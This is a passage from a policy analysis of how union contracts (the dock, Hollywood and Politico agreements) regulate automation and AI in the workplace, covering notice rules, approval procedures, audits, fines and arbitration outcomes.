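- When a producer uses a replica made elsewhere, such as one the actor already owns, the actor must receive at least the minimum day rate. Residuals are due too if the same performance in person would have earned them. Previously the parties could agree on any amount.

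Unlike a replica, a synthetic performer leaves no actor to pay, because generative AI creates it without copying anyone identifiable. The union proposed a "Tilly tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood (Fortune, 2026). Producers would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned in the role, so using a synthetic performer would not have saved them any wages. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who said the studios would not consider the proposal, because they had not yet used synthetic performers and didn't want to set terms for something hypothetical.

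The studios agreed instead to bargain over each use and to show that the synthetic performer adds "significant additional value", which the contract doesn't define. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union may go to arbitration to seek damages, which can exceed what an actor would have earned. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. He may be right for now, but once arbitrators have approved a few uses, producers will know which arguments work and the process will deter them less, which wouldn't happen with a fixed charge.

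Advertisers have agreed to pay a charge for using synthetic performers. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), an advertiser that puts one in a commercial with at least one human on camera owes 1.5 session fees, plus benefit contributions and any applicable fees for showing the commercial. A session fee is the basic payment for a day's filming. All the money goes into the performers' benefit funds. Of the payments described here, this one most resembles the container royalty. It is better designed in one respect, because session fees rise with each wage increase, while the royalty's rate of $1.00 a ton has never risen.

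Its weak point is commercials with no human on camera, for which the contract sets no amount and requires the two sides to bargain in good faith. An advertiser that removes the last actor therefore replaces a known charge with a negotiation it might win. A separate clause forbids using synthetic performers mainly to save money. An advertiser that breaks this rule owes everything a human would have earned, but the union has to prove the motive.

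### Whether a royalty changes the union's interests

Some union members object to any such charge, because a union that earns money from a technology may stop resisting it. There are some grounds for this concern on the docks. The ILA's health plan receives $2.50 for each ton that non-members pack. If ILA members won all of that work back, the plan would lose this income, and recipients of the cash supplements would lose money too. The members who did the packing would earn far more than the royalty was worth, but the others might be worse off. The money for each worker can also rise as the workforce shrinks, so the remaining workers, who still have votes, may gain when others leave.

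However, the ILA's record doesn't show that royalties secured the union's consent to new technology. In the 1960s, with the first royalty already in place, the union won the guaranteed income and the Rules on Containers. In 2024 it struck for a ban on automation while collecting six charges. One reason may be that the royalties depend on how much cargo a terminal handles, not on whether it automates. A terminal that replaces its crane drivers pays no more per ton than before, so the union gains nothing from the change unless the terminal attracts more cargo.

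A charge on claims settled by AI would not have this safeguard, because the clerks' fund would grow with every claim the system took over. The union could reduce the conflict by reserving the money for retraining, severance and health care for people who lose their jobs, rather than paying it to those who remain. The 25-cent dock charge goes further, with part of its revenue subsidising stations where ILA members pack containers. An insurer's clerks could similarly ask for a fund that pays part of the cost of having a person review claims the system has refused.

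## Defining the restricted technology and requiring approval before purchase

If an insurer's clerks want to ban AI, or to approve a system before the insurer buys it, their contract has to describe the technology clearly enough for an arbitrator to recognise it. A flat charge on every claim would not require a definition of AI. Dock unions and employers have found degrees of automation especially hard to describe. Their current contract is clearer where it names a particular machine or specifies what a person must control.

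### "Devoid of human interaction"

Until the end of September 2030, employers may not develop "fully-automated" terminals or use "fully-automated" container-handling equipment. USMX and the ILA define the term as "devoid of human interaction".

Very little meets that definition. Even highly automated terminals employ people to secure containers on ships, repair machines and deal with faults, so the ban on terminals probably rules out nothing that an operator would want to build. The ban on equipment has more effect, but its limits are vague. It clearly covers a driverless vehicle that carries containers from ship to yard without any human help. But if a control-room worker has to restart the vehicle twice a shift, the employer can call that human interaction, because the contract doesn't say how much is required.

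Yard cranes had already exposed this weakness. A rail-mounted gantry crane straddles a block of stacked containers and moves them within it. During the last contract negotiations, Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice-president, wrote in *The ILA's Fight Against Automation* that these cranes did 95 per cent of their work automatically. An operator took over only for the last six feet, to place the container on a truck. Daggett had good reason to stress such a figure, but a crane falls outside the definition even if an operator controls only those six feet.

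The 2018 contract between USMX and the ILA used the same phrase and dealt with partly automated machines separately. Employers could not introduce "semi-automated equipment or technology/automation" until both sides had agreed on staffing and protections for workers. The contract didn't define "semi-automated". Transport Topics' *Talks Stall as Union, Terminal Operators Hit Roadblock Over Automation* reports that negotiations for the contract had broken down in December 2017 because the two sides could not agree on what "fully-automated" and "semi-automated" meant. Seven years later the union halted talks again, over employers' proposed language on semi-automated equipment, according to Angell's *Zero automation tolerance* (2024).

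The negotiators eventually dropped the word "semi-automation". Article XI, the technology article of the current contract, has rules for particular kinds of crane instead. They also narrowed the ban on full automation, which in 2018 had covered all "equipment". Read literally, the old version banned a sensor that automatically checks the temperature of a refrigerated container. The new version covers only equipment that handles containers, so an inspection drone, for example, now needs approval but isn't banned.

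### Rules for particular cranes

Yard cranes already running when the contract took effect may continue as they are, with the same staffing. Negotiators call this "red-circling". It was a significant concession by the union, whose president, Harold Daggett, had demanded an end to semi-automated operations in Virginia and in Bayonne, New Jersey, according to a terminal operator who spoke to gCaptain.

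Workers may operate newer yard cranes remotely, but an ILA member must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when the crane serves a ship or a truck. A crane that automated all but the last six feet of that movement would violate this rule. The wording is less clear about what cranes do between ships and trucks. They spend much of their time rearranging containers so that the next one needed is on top, and an employer could argue that software may do this alone overnight. The employer would still have to take such a system through the approval procedure.

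The contract also requires one operator per machine while a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, so a terminal with 12 new cranes needs 12 operators during those hours. Without this rule, one person in an office could oversee several cranes and step in when needed. When the terminal is serving only a ship, the number of operators depends on local negotiations, subject to approval by USMX and the international union. When it is serving only trucks, the contract sets no coastwide minimum. A terminal could therefore reduce its crews by serving ships and trucks at different times, if the savings outweighed the delays.

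Software may assist the operator, and an appendix lists examples, including cameras, sensors that help position a load, and controls that stop a container from swaying. According to the appendix, a skilled operator using these aids can work with two-inch gaps between containers. The appendix is largely a reply to employers, who had maintained that they needed automated cranes to pack containers more densely. It doesn't settle how much software can do before the operator stops being in control. If the two sides disagree about a particular aid, they have to use the approval procedure, including arbitration if necessary.

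The rule for ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, is much simpler. No port may operate them remotely during the contract, and anyone can check compliance by looking for an operator in the cab. But the ban doesn't limit how much of the operator's work can be automated, so a terminal could seek approval for software that performs most of the lift while a worker watches from the cab.

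### What counts as AI in clerical work

The clerical ban instead protects a list of tasks from "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing". The contract defines none of these three terms. The 2018 version had no such ban, although it already reserved computer input and output for clerks.

Defining the tasks makes the ban harder to evade. An employer gains nothing by calling its product "advanced analytics" if the product does the timekeeping, and a technology nobody had thought of in 2025 would probably count as automation. The drawback is that "automation" also describes ordinary software, since the protected tasks include working out how many days a container has been in storage, which any spreadsheet can do. The contract elsewhere expects clerks to use computers, so an arbitrator would be unlikely to conclude that they must count the days by hand.

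The next sentence of the same clause requires employers to bring certain technologies to a joint committee if they affect clerks' jobs. One of these is optical character recognition, which reads container numbers from camera images, and modern versions use AI. If the ban covered all such systems, the committee would have no reason to discuss them. The two sentences are consistent only if AI may help a clerk with a task but may not perform it.

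Another provision requires clerks at the terminal gate to visually confirm every truck movement in real time, not from a recording, and check it against the appointment system. A camera can therefore read the number as long as a clerk also confirms the movement.

Even so, far fewer clerks might be enough. Suppose six clerks each handle one lane of 30 trucks an hour. If cameras reduce the clerk's part to a 20-second check, one clerk can confirm all 180 trucks. A person would still confirm every movement, but the other five clerks would have no work at the gate. The ban doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't set a number of clerks. The union would have to protect those jobs through its right to negotiate staffing before the cameras arrive.

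### From the first letter to an award

An employer that wants new technology must write to the ILA locals concerned and to the two co-chairs of the New Technology Committee, which has three members from each side. Dennis Daggett is the union's co-chair. According to a sample letter, the employer has to explain the technology, its effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, the proposed staffing, any new work, and how each craft's current process would change. The employer must also promise to provide training.

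Finally, the employer certifies that it has not yet bought any of the equipment or software. The 2018 contract barred employers from introducing technology without agreement, but it didn't stop them from buying it. A terminal operator that has already paid for a dozen cranes will fight much harder to use them, and an arbitrator may be reluctant to leave them idle.

The local parties then have 120 days to negotiate. During that time the employer may demonstrate the technology, normally for up to 30 days, to show that it works as the letter described. The employer can't buy the technology before approval, so the vendor has to lend it, which is easier to arrange for software than for a crane. If the local parties agree, the co-chairs have up to 30 days to review the agreement. If the local parties don't agree, the dispute escalates on the following schedule.

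| Stage | Latest day | If the employer writes on January 4, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Local talks end | 120 | May 4 |
| New Technology Committee's time runs out | 150 | June 3 |
| Unresolved issues go to arbitration | 180 | July 3 |
| Arbitrator issues an award | 210, plus the length of the hearing | August 2, plus the length of the hearing |

Neither side can extend a deadline alone. The contract names two arbitrators, J.J. Pierson and Richard Adelman, so the parties can't lose months arguing over whom to appoint. They could still lose time in the hearing, which has no time limit.

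Each approval covers a single port or terminal. A company that wants the same system at five terminals has to negotiate five times, and a local that accepts weak terms doesn't bind the others. However, the union may have to send experienced negotiators to five places at once.

A shorter process applies to minor technology, meaning technology that doesn't change staffing levels or job functions or reduce hours. The employer still gives written notice before buying, and the co-chairs have 15 days to decide whether the change is minor. If both agree that it is, the employer can skip the rest of the usual procedure. A terminal might use this process to replace the checkers' old handheld computers with faster ones. If the new devices also allowed one checker to do the work of two, the change wouldn't qualify.

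If either co-chair refuses the shorter route, the employer has to use the full one. The contract doesn't specify what happens if the co-chairs fail to answer within 15 days. A union copying this clause should add that silence means refusal, because an employer would otherwise be tempted to treat it as consent.

### Who bears the cost of delay

Until the parties agree or an arbitrator rules, the terminal keeps working as before. In 1960 the Pacific employers could use their own staffing while a dispute continued, and their successors still have strong rights. PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025) quotes the current Pacific coast contract, which forbids the union from interfering with changes of method that use labour-saving devices.

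The side that loses more from a delay has more reason to compromise. Suppose a new system would save a terminal $20,000 a week. A full dispute takes at least 210 days, or 30 weeks, so it would cost the employer at least $600,000 in savings. Even if the employer expects an arbitrator to approve the system on the terms it wants, it should be willing to pay the union almost $600,000, in cash or extra jobs, to start at once. Under the 1960 rule, the employer would collect the savings during the dispute, so the union would have more reason to compromise.

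The ILA used to have a much weaker rule. Daggett says that in the early 2000s employers could introduce any new equipment they wanted after giving 120 days' notice, and calls this a loophole. The union gained protections for workers in the 2012–13 negotiations. In 2018 it won the requirement that both sides agree.

That requirement came close to a veto. The 2018 procedure allowed 90 days for local talks, 30 for the committee, 30 for a smaller panel and 15 more with an outside adviser, a total of 165 days. The procedure ended there, and nobody had the power to impose an answer, so the old method could remain indefinitely if the union refused to agree. The Spokesman-Review described this as "an effective veto" over partly automated systems and reported that employers had offered to extend it, but the union wanted a complete ban.

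Through its strike and the talks that followed, the ILA gained its bans on remote ship-to-shore cranes and clerical AI, the rule against early purchases, and a right to independent audits. But it can no longer block anything else by withholding agreement, because an arbitrator can now decide. Pierson, one of the two arbitrators, was also one of the two advisers named in 2018, but those advisers could only help the parties reach a settlement.

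The arbitrator can't authorise technology that the contract bans outright unless the two sides change the contract. For other technology, the contract's language about resolving "open issues" and negotiating "implementation" suggests that the arbitrator will usually set conditions rather than reject the system. A union official would be wrong to tell members that the company can't install anything without their consent.

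The arbitrator may also have less contract language to rely on than the union would like. The 2018 contract required the parties to determine how many positions a technology affected and to provide similar hours in remaining or new jobs. The present version omits this requirement, although it still obliges management, in general terms, to protect the workforce. USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* keeps the 2018 terms in force except where the settlement modifies them, so the union might argue that the requirement still applies, but stating it in the contract would be safer.

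### Software that changes after the purchase

A crane does much the same work for decades, but software companies add AI features to products their customers already use, and AI developers replace their leading models every few months. A rule that applies only to an employer's purchases will miss many of these changes.

USMX and the ILA partly anticipated this. Besides the rule on purchases, employers may not implement new technology without completing the procedure, so the procedure also covers programs that a terminal leases or writes itself. Further rules apply to the terminal operating system, the software that tracks containers and plans their movement. The employer must refer any change that "will alter job functions" to the joint committee. Selected clerks must also have the chance to review major updates with management before installation, and if the local union and management can't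 agree on an update, it goes to the committee too. Security updates and changes that don't affect what the system does are exempt.

These rules rely heavily on the employer to recognise that an update matters. If a vendor describes a new model only as "performance improvements", a manager may sincerely regard it as routine. The contract is also not entirely clear on whether a referred update must go through the whole seven-month procedure or only be reviewed by the committee.

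Requiring full approval for everything would be the opposite mistake. If a vendor updates a program every two weeks and each update starts a 210-day procedure, 15 procedures will soon be running at once, more than any local union could study. A version of the 15-day route for minor technology is much more important for software than for cranes, and the parties will also need a short list of updates that require no notice.

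Seven months is also long enough for the vendor to replace the model it demonstrated. An approval tied to one version would then be out of date before the employer could use it. The parties could instead approve a function within stated limits. For example, they could allow a system to draft answers to customers but not to send them until an employee has read them. The approval would remain valid when the model changed, and the union could reopen it if the system exceeded those limits.

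### A scheduling program gains an AI feature

Suppose the insurer with 60 claims clerks has used the same scheduling program for six years, with a supervisor entering everyone's shifts by hand. In March the vendor adds a free feature that predicts how many claims will arrive and proposes shifts to match. The supervisor now approves the week's roster with one click.

The clerks' contract might require notice before the insurer buys AI software (a purchase trigger) or before it uses software in a way that changes how shifts are assigned (a change-of-function trigger). The two versions would have these results over the following year.

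| Event | Purchase trigger | Change-of-function trigger |
|---|---|---|
| March: a free update adds the AI feature | No notice | Notice before the insurer turns it on |
| July: the vendor replaces the model, and the screens look the same | No notice | Unclear, unless the contract also counts changes in results |
| November: the insurer renews its subscription | Notice, if renewal counts as a purchase | No notice |
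| January: the insurer buys a second AI product but uses it only to print the same rosters | Notice | No notice |

Under the purchase trigger, the clerks would learn of the feature at least eight months late, and then receive notice of a printing tool that doesn't affect them. The trigger's one advantage is that an invoice proves when the insurer bought something, whereas a change of function is easier to dispute. The insurer could argue that the program only makes suggestions and the supervisor still assigns the shifts. The clerks should therefore define the change as any use of software to "propose, rank or decide" shifts, so that it applies even when a supervisor clicks to approve them.

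Copying the dock wording would be a mistake here because it applies to changes that alter job functions, and the clerks still settle the same claims, only at different hours. The supervisor's function has changed, but supervisors are outside the bargaining unit. A trigger for algorithmic management has to refer to decisions that affect employees, such as those about hours and pay.

The July update is the hardest case because the insurer may not know about it. The new model might assign many more split shifts even though the feature's name and purpose haven't changed. The union could ask for a second trigger based on results, such as requiring notice if weekly hours change by a tenth or more for more than six of the 60 clerks within a month of an update. This rule would catch changes the vendor never mentioned, though it would sometimes produce a false alarm when business was unusually slow.

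Notice is of limited use if the insurer can't keep the old method. A terminal can leave a new crane switched off, but a company that uses software over the internet may receive an update whether or not it wants one. The insurer would need to secure the right to disable new features, or delay them until the procedure is over, before it signs with a vendor. The clerks can't negotiate with the vendor, but they can require the insurer to obtain that right. The best time to ask is at the next subscription renewal, while the insurer can still choose another product.

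Notice before any purchase, and again before any change in use, would probably work best for the clerks. The length of notice could depend on the change. The dock contract's 120 days of talks may be reasonable for a system that could eliminate half the jobs, while the Politico journalists' contract called for 60 days' notice of new AI.

### The Writers Guild's terms

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, limited how studios could use AI-written text to reduce a writer's pay and credit, rather than requiring studios to get approval for AI.

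The Hollywood writers' contract defines generative AI. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints the clause, in which the parties acknowledge that definitions vary but agree that the term generally means AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content", such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The clause excludes "traditional AI", such as the technology behind visual effects and programs that perform "operational and analytical functions".

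General-purpose models make it difficult to separate generative uses from analytical ones. A studio might use the same model to write a scene and to rank submitted scripts. Writing the scene is clearly generative, but the studio could call the ranking analytical. If the model also wrote a paragraph explaining each rank, the ranking would produce written material too.

The contract's most important rule, however, covers both generative and traditional AI. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that neither counts as a writer, and nothing that either produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated screenplay, it has to treat the writer as the script's first writer and can't pay only for a rewrite. The AI text also can't reduce the writer's credit or count against the additional rights that some original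 writers receive.

A studio may therefore generate as many drafts as it likes, but it can't pay a writer less to fix them. This holds regardless of when the studio bought the software or whether the vendor has since replaced the model, so the union doesn't have to inspect updates. It needs to know where a draft came from, and companies must tell writers if any material they provide contains AI-generated text. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* says this duty also covers AI-generated notes on a script.

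Writers can also choose to use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to use it. Most algorithmic management doesn't allow a similar choice. For example, one clerk can't opt out of a program that assigns everyone's shifts.

The WGA's approach depends on studios paying writers by the script, which lets the contract fix the price however long the work takes. The insurer pays its clerks by the hour, so if they only approve AI decisions, at 200 an hour, the wage cost of a claim falls from $10 to 15 cents. The insurer would still save that money if the contract declared that AI is not a clerk. The clerks would need a minimum time or a fixed payment for each claim, in addition to a rule about who does the work.

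The AI terms also don't require a studio to hire a writer. The WGA relies on other parts of its contract for that, including a rule that many television series must employ two writers during production in addition to the head writer. In 2026 the union extended this rule to more series. Crew minimums serve the same purpose on the docks.

Older rules can sometimes cover new uses of AI too. The WGA now tells members to refuse if a company asks to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting. The union already opposed demands for unpaid writing, and it reasons that a transcript gives the company written material for free, so it didn't need to define transcription software to take this position.

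The 2023 contract also required each company to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how it used and intended to use AI. The WGA's April 2026 agreement with the studios keeps all the earlier protections and requires a company to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work for training a commercial AI system (WGA, 2026). The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment.

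The duty to give notice applies only if the licence goes to an unaffiliated company, the studio receives compensation, and the system is available to the public. A studio that trains its own internal model on its scripts does not have to give notice under this clause. The clause also does not require notice before the studio signs the licence, so the union may learn of a deal too late to change it. The studios promise only to discuss payment.

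The WGA drafted one point more carefully than most unions do. Its agreement with the studios states that neither the meetings nor the notices waive the union's rights under the National Labor Relations Act, including its right to request information. An employer can't later argue that the union accepted two meetings a year in place of its other legal rights.

The new agreement runs for four years, until May 1, 2030, while its predecessor lasted less than three. The dock contract lasts six years. A long term carries little risk for a payment rule, because the rule applies to text from any model. A definition that lists examples, or a procedure designed around today's products, is more likely to need changes before the contract expires. Unions that use either could ask for the right to renegotiate that clause each year without reopening wages, with the existing terms staying in force until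 the two sides agree on new ones.

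## Detecting and penalising violations

A duty to give notice protects workers only if they can find out when an employer ignores it. This is harder with software than with a crane, because a terminal operator can change a program overnight without workers seeing it. To address this, USMX and the ILA gave selected union members access to part of the terminal's software and set the penalty for violations in advance.

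### What the clerks can look up

Terminal operating systems record who entered or changed each piece of information. Article VIII, section 3(d), of USMX's contract requires every terminal operator and container depot to open this record to a limited number of ILA clerks, such as the chief clerk, the dock boss or the shop steward. Both sides agree on which clerks get access. The contract calls their accounts "superuser-type" profiles, but the clerks can change an entry only if their ordinary job already allows it.

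When a truck passes through a gate, the history should show an ILA clerk's user name beside the arrival. If it shows an IT department account or an automatic process instead, the chief clerk has evidence that someone or something else did work reserved for ILA members.

The history is much less useful when a clerk's name does appear. A program could draft a ship's whole loading plan and a clerk could save it with one click, and the entry would look the same as if the clerk had spent the morning on it. USMX and the ILA evidently knew about this problem, because they agreed to develop a method for confirming who does the computer input. They accepted that the method would vary between terminals because their systems differ. Until a terminal has such a method, timing may be the best clue, since a clerk can't plan a ship in a few seconds.

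### Bringing in an auditor

If the history appears to show a violation of the clerks' jurisdiction, the local union can request an audit. USMX and the international union choose the auditor together. The audit must begin within 60 days of the request, and the auditor must report to the New Technology Committee within 30 days of finishing. If the audit takes 45 days, the union could wait 135 days for the report.

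The contract sets no limit on how long an audit may last. It also has no procedure for resolving a deadlock over who should conduct one, although it names the arbitrators who settle disputes about new technology. A union copying the clause could name an auditor and a substitute in the contract.

A more serious gap concerns which technology the union can audit. The clause covers new technology that "has completed the implementation procedure", meaning the approval process. Read literally, it lets the union audit an employer that obtained approval and then broke the terms, but not one that never sought approval. An arbitrator would probably reject that reading, because skipping the procedure is the most obvious way to violate the technology article. A union drafting its own clause would still be safer writing "any technology in use".

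A joint Jurisdiction Committee must visit any port that complains of a violation of the ILA's jurisdiction and report within 30 days of the visit. The committee can hire an independent fact-finder if its members agree.

Deadlines matter because commitments without them can go unmet. In June 2024 the ILA (2024) complained that it had waited "almost two contract periods" for an audit of the jobs that new technology had created. The current contract reaffirms the commitment to develop a system for auditing those jobs but again sets no deadline.

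### What a violation costs

If an audit finds a violation of the technology article, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day into the port's container royalty fund. Because the sum is fixed, the union does not have to prove its losses. An older agreement reprinted in the contract justifies its own penalty of $1,000 per violation by citing "the difficulty of proving specific damages".

A full year of fines comes to $3.65 million. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, a dockworker who works 2,080 hours earns $112,320 before overtime and benefits. A year of fines therefore equals the straight-time pay of about 32 workers.

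A terminal that replaces five gate clerks with software saves $561,600 a year in wages, but a year of daily fines would total more than six times that. A terminal that replaces 40 workers saves about $4.49 million and comes out roughly $840,000 ahead even if it pays the fine every day of the year. Savings on benefits and overtime would increase that gain, while the cost of the system would reduce it.

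The fine also becomes a weaker penalty as wages rise. It equalled the pay of 39 workers at the top rate when the contract began and will equal the pay of 28 in the contract's final year. The negotiators could have prevented this by setting the fine in hours of pay instead of dollars.

The contract doesn't specify the day the fine starts, and adding one sentence would fix this. Suppose the terminal with five missing clerks saves $1.12 million over two years before anyone notices the violation. If the fine starts when the committee notifies the terminal, and the terminal removes the software within 30 days, it pays $300,000 and keeps more than $800,000 of the savings. If the fine starts on the first day of the violation, the terminal owes more than $7 million.

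For work that belongs to the clerks, the union may get a better result from the Jurisdiction Committee, which can award actual damages and direct them to the workers who lost out. The royalty fund pays cash supplements to eligible workers across the port, so the five clerks would have no special claim on the fine. A party that loses before the committee also owes $10,000 for each day it fails to comply with the award. This charge can apply to a local union as well as an employer, whereas the daily penalty in the 1960 Pacific agreement applied only to the union's side.

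Other unions couldn't copy the dock figure unchanged. The insurer with 60 claims clerks pays them about $3.28 million a year, at $30 an hour for a 35-hour week. A fine of $3.65 million would exceed the entire payroll it could save, so the insurer would almost certainly refuse to sign. A charge of, say, twice the wages for every hour of work the software took over would deter both large and small violations, provided the union had a good chance of catching them.

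### When the ILA can stop work

The contract's stronger sanction is a strike at the terminal. If an operator violates the technology article and "refuses to acknowledge the violation", the ILA may withhold labour despite its no-strike promise.

Suppose a terminal moves 1,500 containers a day and earns $200 on each. A stoppage would interrupt $300,000 of revenue a day, 30 times the fine. The terminal might recover some of that later, but meanwhile ships would be waiting and carriers would be threatening to call elsewhere. Even if it could easily afford the fine for 40 missing workers, it could not keep the software for long if the rest of its workforce stayed away.

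A finding from an auditor whom the employer helped choose also makes it much safer for the union to stop work. If the union stopped work on a suspicion that proved wrong, it would itself break the contract and could face a court order or a claim for damages.

The weak point is the word "acknowledge", because an operator could admit the violation, pay $10,000 a day and leave the system running. The ILA would then need a final decision from the grievance procedure or the Jurisdiction Committee, which would give it a separate right to refuse work if the operator defied the decision. But if an arbitrator has to break a deadlock in the Jurisdiction Committee and the employer asks a federal court to overturn the award, the union may not withhold labour as long as the employer pays the daily damages. The employer must still obey the award while the case continues, but the penalty for disobeying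 is again $10,000 a day. If the employer loses the case, it also pays the other side's legal fees.

The no-strike clause also has a small drafting problem. It lists the provisions that permit a stoppage, including Article VIII, section 3(g), which bans AI from clerical work but contains no right to stop work. That right is in section 3(e), so the reference is probably a numbering mistake. The union should still be protected, because the list correctly includes the same right in the technology article. A local that read the mistake as permission to strike without an audit would be taking a considerable risk.

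The threat is worth less in workplaces such as call centres, where the employer can more easily do without the strikers.

### The truck gate at Mobile

The ILA had neither the new audit right nor the clerical AI ban when it disputed the use of an automated truck gate in Mobile, Alabama, in 2024. On June 10 it cancelled talks with USMX due to start the next day, saying it had discovered that APM Terminals and its sister company Maersk Line were using an "Auto Gate" to process trucks without ILA labour. The union had first identified the system at Mobile and believed other ports had it too. It called the system's use a clear violation of the 2018 contract and refused to meet the employers until they resolved the matter.

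The union didn't explain in its announcement how it had made the discovery. As Angell (2024) reports in *Pardon the interruption*, a labour source in Mobile said that the local had only recently learned of APM's technology projects, and that the company had not given the notice the contract required. The source also described changes that workers could see. APM had put cameras on its yard tractors, and drivers now had to stop at new lights on the container cranes, where a longshore worker had typically directed traffic.

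But another source said the technology had been at Mobile for some time and the union was using it as leverage in local talks over staffing. According to Angell, Mobile was the only port where those talks remained unsettled. Maersk denied any violation. In October APM Terminals told Reuters that the automated gate had been there since the terminal opened in 2008 (*US Port Strike Throws Spotlight on Big Union Foe*, 2024). USMX declined to comment.

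If APM was right about the date, the union had either overlooked or tolerated the gate for 16 years. Alternatively, the gate may have been old, but later software had taken over more of the clerks' work there. Records of what the system did each year and who confirmed the trucks could have settled the question. The union had only its members' observations, including that the number of IT staff on the terminals was growing. It suspected that Maersk's IT department in Charlotte, North Carolina, was taking over ILA work.

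The two sides had not resolved the dispute when the ILA went on strike that October, and no ruling on the Mobile gate has become public. The new contract addresses part of the complaint by requiring clerks to confirm every truck movement by sight as it happens. It also says that a departure from the union's jurisdiction doesn't waive the union's rights unless the local union and the employer have agreed, which would weaken a defence based on 16 years of practice. But an employer with an old gate could cite another clause that lets existing "operating models" continue.

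### No public test since 2025

By early December 2026, no audit, daily fine or technology arbitration under the new contract had become public. The ILA's headlines from spring to autumn 2026 mention a fight with another union over jobs in Chicago but no technology case. In August, Harold Daggett, the union's president, told delegates in Texas that members had to move more containers per hour to give employers no reason to automate. "We must show the shippers that we can do what machines cannot," he said, according to the ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026). The announcement does not mention audits or fines.

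This lack of public reports is weak evidence that employers are complying, since undetected violations would go unreported too. Auditors report to a joint committee, which does not have to publish anything, and employers may prefer to settle quietly. In December 2025, for instance, the ILA reported that the Jurisdiction Committee had reached an outcome at the Port of Virginia after two days of round-the-clock meetings. The procedure is also new. If an employer had proposed a system on the day the parties signed the contract, in March 2025, approval could have taken until October of that year, and the union would have had nothing to audit until then.

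### Two AI products at Politico

Journalists have gone further than dockworkers in enforcing an AI clause. The PEN Guild, a union of more than 200 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI that materially affects job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

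The case concerned two products:

- **Live Summaries** appeared during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. The summaries ran near the top of the homepage without human editing and outside the normal publishing system.
- **Report-Builder**, made with the company Capitol AI, produced 500-word policy reports for subscribers to Politico Pro. The reports had headlines and cited journalists' articles, but no editor reviewed them. According to Mammoth Times (2025), one invented lobbying causes for a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild", and another treated *Roe v. Wade* as still in force.

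Mammoth Times reports that Politico defended Report-Builder by arguing that engineers had built it, so it fell outside the newsroom and the contract. The arbitrator rejected this argument, which would have let employers escape almost any AI clause by giving the project to another department. He ruled on November 26, 2025, that Politico had launched both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. According to the union, whose account naturally emphasises the findings in its favour, he found that nobody had corrected factual errors in the summaries and that the reports contained "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards.

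Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its editor-in-chief, John Harris, said they respected the decision but that the company had to "adapt quickly", Press Gazette reported. The two sides then negotiated over a remedy for months. In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

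| Date | Event | Months since the first launch |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Live Summaries launches; the union files its first grievances | 0 |
| October 2024 | Politico uses Live Summaries again | 1 |
| March 2025 | Report-Builder launches | 7 |
| July 11, 2025 | Arbitration hearing | 11 |
| November 26, 2025 | Ruling | 15 |
| May 2026 | Agreement to shut both products | 21 |

In its announcement, the union dates its first grievances over both products to August 2024, but Mammoth Times reports that Report-Builder launched later. If that launch date is right, the August grievances can only have concerned Live Summaries, and the remedy for Report-Builder came about 14 months after its launch rather than 21.

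The union won completely but still had to wait. The company launched its second product while a grievance over the first was pending. After losing, it could keep Report-Builder available for six months because the arbitrator's finding did not automatically remove it. Neither of the union's announcements mentions compensation.

At the docks' fine of $10,000 a day, Politico would have owed more than $4 million for 14 months of Report-Builder, but only about $50,000 for Live Summaries, which ran for a four-day convention and a one-night debate. A product used only at big events should carry a charge per use, much like the $1,000 that the docks' container rules charge for each container handled in breach of them.

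The dock agreement also provides a faster way to get a ruling. Once the co-chairs of the industry appeals committee have considered a dispute, the president of the ILA or the chairman of USMX can skip the remaining steps and demand expedited arbitration. An arbitrator must convene a hearing within 24 hours and normally gives a short decision at the end. Politico's journalists waited more than four months after their hearing for a ruling. Assessing a complicated system would take longer than the dock procedure allows, but an arbitrator could have decided in an afternoon whether anyone had edited the summaries.

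### A score behind a manager's decision

Politico's journalists easily found the AI products because the company published one on its homepage and sold the other to subscribers. They could see the errors and knew their editors hadn't checked the text. AI that manages workers may leave no evidence that those workers can see.

Suppose the insurer's software gives each claims clerk a weekly "reliability" score. Only supervisors can view it, and they also decide who works weekends. A clerk who gets three weekends in a row asks why, and the supervisor says that someone had to cover them. The supervisor may be answering honestly, if they glanced at the score and didn't think about how much it affected the decision. The clerk has no reason to suspect software or file a grievance.

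Figures for the whole group could reveal a connection between scores and weekend shifts. Say that 20 of the 60 clerks work weekends in a given month. If the scores had no connection with the roster, about seven of the 20 lowest-scoring clerks would work weekends, and the chance of 12 or more doing so would be about one in 370. If the union found 12, that would be strong evidence of a connection, but it wouldn't establish the cause. New clerks might have low scores because they are still learning, and weekend shifts because they lack seniority.

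To separate these explanations, the union would need to know what the supervisor saw before making the roster. The insurer would have to keep, and let the union inspect:

- a list of every program that scores, ranks or makes recommendations about employees, including features inside products bought for another purpose
- the data that each program uses about a clerk
- each score, with its date and the version of the software that produced it
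- a record of which manager opened the score, when, and what decision followed
- the cases in which a manager rejected the software's recommendation

Dock clerks can see roughly the equivalent of the fourth item for containers, because the terminal's history records who accessed or changed information. Detecting the hidden score would require the same access to records about people.

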